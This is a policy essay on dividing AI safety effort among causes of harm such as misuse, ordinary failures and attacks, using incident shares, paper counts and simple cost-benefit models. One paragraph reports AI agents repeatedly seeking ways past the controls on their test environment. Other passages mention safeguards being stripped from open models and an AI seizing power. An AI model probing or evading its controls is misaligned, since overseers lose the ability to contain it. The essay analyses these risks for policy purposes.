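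Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use, probably because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict. The evidence is much stronger for developers, but even their low figure could instead reflect the purpose of a model card, which is mainly to tell honest users what the model does badly. Those users have little use for a warning that the model would suit a fraudster.

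The gap for researchers is only five points, and part of it may come from the labelling. OpenAI's model GPT-4o sorted the incidents, while people sorted the researchers' list. When Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on that list as a check, it put 32 risks under malicious use that people had placed elsewhere. If GPT-4o had sorted both, the researchers' figure might have been about 20 per cent.

Researchers give more attention to attacks on AI systems than the incident record would suggest. Security flaws and attacks make up 6 per cent of their list but only 1 per cent of the incidents. This fits the older complaint that research on fooling classifiers no longer reflected what real attackers do.

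However, a list of risks doesn't measure spending. A framework may list a danger once no matter how many people are working on it, and frameworks are usually meant to be complete.

### Where published research goes

Counts of research papers come closer to measuring effort. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35 per cent were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 19 per cent on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 per cent on alignment training (adjusting a model's behaviour to what people want).

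This distribution matches neither the recorded shares of harm nor the worst fears about AI. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Convenience may explain the distribution better than any theory of priorities. Of the safety papers, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics, which researchers can calculate without fieldwork, while 0.8 per cent drew on deployed systems and 1.1 per cent on studies of people.

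Silva chose a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and put the 4,226 papers on fairness, privacy and similar issues in a separate class called ethics. Neither class has a heading for fraud, and the ten conferences don't include the main ones on computer security, where work on fraud often appears. A paper's topic also doesn't always show which cause of harm it addresses. An interpretability method might help to find a biased hiring model or a deceptive agent, so nobody can say how much of that 35 per cent is work against attackers.

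*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as safety research, and argues that the field's boundaries influence which problems get priority. Companies' safety frameworks show how this can happen. According to Silva, they mostly specify when to act on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and few cover discrimination. Cohere's framework is an exception because it covers harm in ordinary use.

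Research on products in everyday use is scarce even under a broad definition. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' matched a search for terms linked to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and false output. About 22 papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The period studied ended before most of the lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths, so researchers may have taken up these topics since.

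Strauss and colleagues blame incentives and limited access to data. The companies have detailed logs of how people use their products, but publishing findings from them could hurt sales or help someone sue. The researchers propose giving outsiders graded access, with more for accredited auditors, and legally protecting companies that share data. Such data would also help show which safety measures work, which we need to know to divide the money sensibly.

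### What the next million dollars would prevent

A cause's share shows how much harm there is to prevent, but not how much of it anyone can prevent. For someone deciding where to put the next unit of effort, the relevant quantity is

harm prevented = *H* × *f*,

where *H* is the harm from a cause and *f* is the fraction of it that the extra effort would remove. Suppose misuse causes 30 units of harm and ordinary use 70. The next million dollars would remove 10 per cent of the harm from misuse or 2 per cent of the harm from ordinary use. Spending it on misuse prevents 3 units and spending it on ordinary use prevents 1.4, so the smaller cause deserves the money.

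| What the next million dollars removes | Harm prevented by work on misuse | Harm prevented by work on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of misuse harm or 2% of ordinary harm | 3 units | 1.4 units |
| 5% of either | 1.5 units | 3.5 units |
| 2% of misuse harm or 10% of ordinary harm | 0.6 units | 7 units |

With 70% of the harm coming from ordinary use and 30% from misuse, work on misuse is the better choice if the fraction of misuse harm it removes is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) the fraction of ordinary-use harm that work on ordinary use removes.

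The proposal to follow the shares is exactly right in one special case. Suppose that each doubling of the money *x* spent on a cause removes a fixed fraction of its original harm *H*. The harm prevented grows as *H* × *c* × ln(*x*), where *c* describes how well the cause responds to spending. One more dollar prevents *H* × *c* ÷ *x*. In the best split, this amount is equal for both causes, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would prevent more harm. Spending should therefore be proportional to *H* × *c*, which matches the shares of harm if *c* is the same for both causes.

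If both causes respond equally well to funding, a $10 million budget is split in proportion to the shares, with $3 million for misuse and $7 million for ordinary use. If misuse responds five times as well, its weight rises from 30 to 150 while ordinary use stays at 70, so misuse gets $6.8 million. The shares are a reasonable starting point for someone with no idea which problem is easier to solve, but even rough evidence about that should change the split substantially.

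Two complications affect the value of *f*. Banks already lose money to some frauds and carmakers to some crashes, so they will pay for part of the research to prevent them, and a public funder should count only what its own money adds. Research also takes years to produce results. Malicious use's share of recorded incidents roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so a programme that matched the 2022 shares could have been badly out of date by the time it produced any.

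Some harms also need two failures. Li and colleagues give the example of invented rulings cited in court, which require both a chatbot that makes them up and a lawyer who doesn't check. If 100 harms all need both failures, work on either chatbots or lawyers could prevent all 100, but a count that assigns each harm to one cause can't show this.

Work on one cause of harm can also make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI systems follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they could also give malicious people finer control. In the example, if the work that prevents 1.4 units of ordinary harm adds 0.5 units of misuse, its net benefit is only 0.9 units. The paper leaves the size of this effect open and recommends that technical papers on alignment briefly assess it.

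### How attackers and users adapt

Work against attackers may achieve less than it first appears to, because attackers look for ways around it. When engineers correct a formula that miscalculates care hours for people with diabetes, nobody is trying to make it fail in another way. But when a company closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another, reword a request or use a different model.

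When British banks introduced cards with a chip and PIN in the 2000s, criminals could no longer easily use copied cards in British shops, and fraud there fell. Fraud online and by telephone rose, partly because people were shopping online more and partly because those purchases didn't need the chip.

Many AI models have no effective safeguards. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that some developers release models without safeguards and that users can cheaply remove other developers' safeguards, especially from models they can download. In the incidents Li and colleagues studied, every known tool used to make fake nudes was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Better safeguards on ChatGPT would not have protected the victims in those cases.

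If a fraction *m* of the prevented harm reappears elsewhere, the real benefit is the apparent benefit multiplied by (1 − *m*). Work on misuse that seemed to prevent 3 units of harm prevents only 1.5 if half the harm moves. Its benefit falls below the 1.4 units from work on ordinary use once *m* exceeds about 53 per cent. But displacement is rarely total. Finding and running an unprotected model takes some effort, so a teenager who wanted to make a fake nude on impulse may give up, while an organised gang would not.

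Users adapt as well. They may trust a safer system too much, use it for more serious tasks, or stop checking it. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 10 per cent of questions and users catch half of the errors, so they act on 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The developer reduces the error rate to 4 per cent, but users now catch only a tenth of the errors, so they act on 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is a fall of 28 per cent, whereas a test of the model alone would show a fall of 60 per cent. If users also ask 200 questions where they used to ask 100, the total number of wrong answers they act on rises from 5 to 7.2.

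This reply weakens the contrast between attackers and accidents but doesn't remove it. Users don't want to be hurt and usually become more careful when they notice an error, whereas an attacker who notices a defence tries to defeat it. Developers can also measure overtrust before a product's release by watching people use it, although few safety researchers seem to do this. Testing a defence against criminals who haven't yet seen it is much harder.

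AI agents that work around restrictions are a harder case. OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways past the controls on their test environment, though they didn't intend harm the way a criminal does. Closing one route may not stop such an agent, so developers need to defend against it much as they would against an attacker.

### Matching measures to causes

"AI safety" covers measures that have little in common, and a measure that works well against one cause may do nothing about another.

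| Measure | Harm it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards, such as refusals and account bans | Misuse, and attacks that trick a model | Attackers move to unprotected models, and honest users meet refusals too |
| Reliability work, such as testing whether an agent behaves consistently | AI failure | Users may check the output less |
| Human oversight, such as review of benefit decisions | AI failure and failures of oversight | Reviewers tend to accept the machine's answer |
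| Deployment rules, such as limits on police use of face recognition | Integration harm, and harm by design if the rules ban a product | Banned tools may remain available abroad |
| Measures outside the model, such as bank checks on payments | Misuse with any tool, and some errors by AI agents | They delay honest customers, and each protects only one route to harm |

Strad, summarising Hoffmann's study of the mechanisms of harm for the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that strict safeguards against misuse unavoidably hinder honest work too, because misuse relies on the same abilities that make a model useful. Other defences are possible against attacks on the system itself. For instance, a car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings and discount the one that reports an obstacle the others don't detect.

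Reliability differs from average accuracy. An agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks might always fail at the same kind of task, which users can learn to avoid, or it might fail at random, so that users can't predict which tasks will fail. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others for developers to measure reliability separately because it lags behind accuracy.

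Having a person check an unreliable system's output often works less well than hoped, because people are bad at watching a machine passively for hours and then reacting within seconds. Teaching them more about AI doesn't always help. Strad reports that people who know a lot about AI tend to distrust its predictions, which can lead to poor decisions.

Unlike all of these, a bank's check on a payment doesn't depend on which model the criminal used, or whether they used one at all. When a customer suddenly tries to send their savings to a new account, the bank can hold the payment and phone them on a number it already has. British banks have a good reason to do this, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims whom a fraudster tricked into making a transfer.

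Such checks would also help against scams that don't involve AI. If they prevented a tenth of the roughly $68 billion that Gallup estimates Americans lost to scams in 2025, they would save $6.8 billion a year, of which only about $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion would come from AI-related scams. A funder who counted only AI harm would miss around nine-tenths of the benefit and might choose a worse project.

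Li and colleagues likewise call for more attention to non-technical measures. They want the public to learn more about AI's limits, and cite a Canadian lawyer who filed cases invented by ChatGPT and said she hadn't known it could make things up. Warning labels on AI products would help people like her, but not the many victims who never use those products.

They also want regulators to act against tools built for abuse, since existing laws such as the US Take It Down Act leave victims to get fake nudes removed after someone has spread them. Stopping people from making these images would spare victims that burden. Because these tools are designed to cause harm, banning them addresses that harm far more directly than any improvement to a general-purpose model.

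Their remaining proposal, which is more technical, is to track where images and recordings come from and to detect fakes. They acknowledge objections to it. A fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake, and political lies depend more on how people spread them than on how they make them. Detection seems more promising against scams, which work only if the victim believes the fake.

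### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and argue for making society harder to damage. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part. One of their reasons is that highly capable models will continue to be widely available. If they are right, some will reach people who want to do harm, however carefully the leading companies train their own models.

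Resilience also makes the dispute over shares less important. A hospital that can keep treating patients using paper records during an outage is better prepared for both a cyberattack and a faulty update. In the earlier example, a measure that reduced all harm by 3 per cent would prevent 3 units whether attackers caused 30 of the 100 units or 70, so someone who doubts every published share could still support it.

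Others have made related arguments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding dangerous capabilities and changing how developers build or release models, and proposes helping society adapt as well. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that tests of a model before release predict risk poorly, because harm also depends on how many people use the model and in what setting. It offers a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is.

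The need seems real in some places. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Some funding is also available, since the OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience among its three priority programmes. But neglect alone doesn't show that more spending would do much good. The first projects in a neglected field are often the most valuable, but a field may also be neglected because nobody knows what would work. "Resilience" can mean anything from a bank's callback to the reform of a whole profession, so *f* has to be estimated project by project.

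Another objection is that if AI transforms society within a few years, banks and hospitals may not have time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that slow institutional change will limit how fast it spreads. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that their arguments, including the claim about institutions, understate AI's impact. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI spreads.

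People who put catastrophic risk first object, more basically, that resilience only helps if someone is left to recover. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". On the rare-event argument, even a tiny reduction in the chance of such a disaster could be worth more than eliminating all voice-clone scams. Silva rejects this ranking, arguing that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it and that racism is already catastrophic for Black people.

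The two programmes overlap more than this exchange suggests. Better defences against hacking would protect hospitals from criminals and also make it harder for an AI system to seize computers it shouldn't control. The programmes' priorities differ when recovery would be impossible. If an AI system could permanently take power from humanity, paper records and bank checks would be no substitute for preventing it. The case for work on alignment and control would then depend on how likely such a takeover is and how much the work would help. A funder who can't settle those questions could reserve part of the budget for preventing irreversible disasters and divide the rest according to how much recorded harm each project would prevent.
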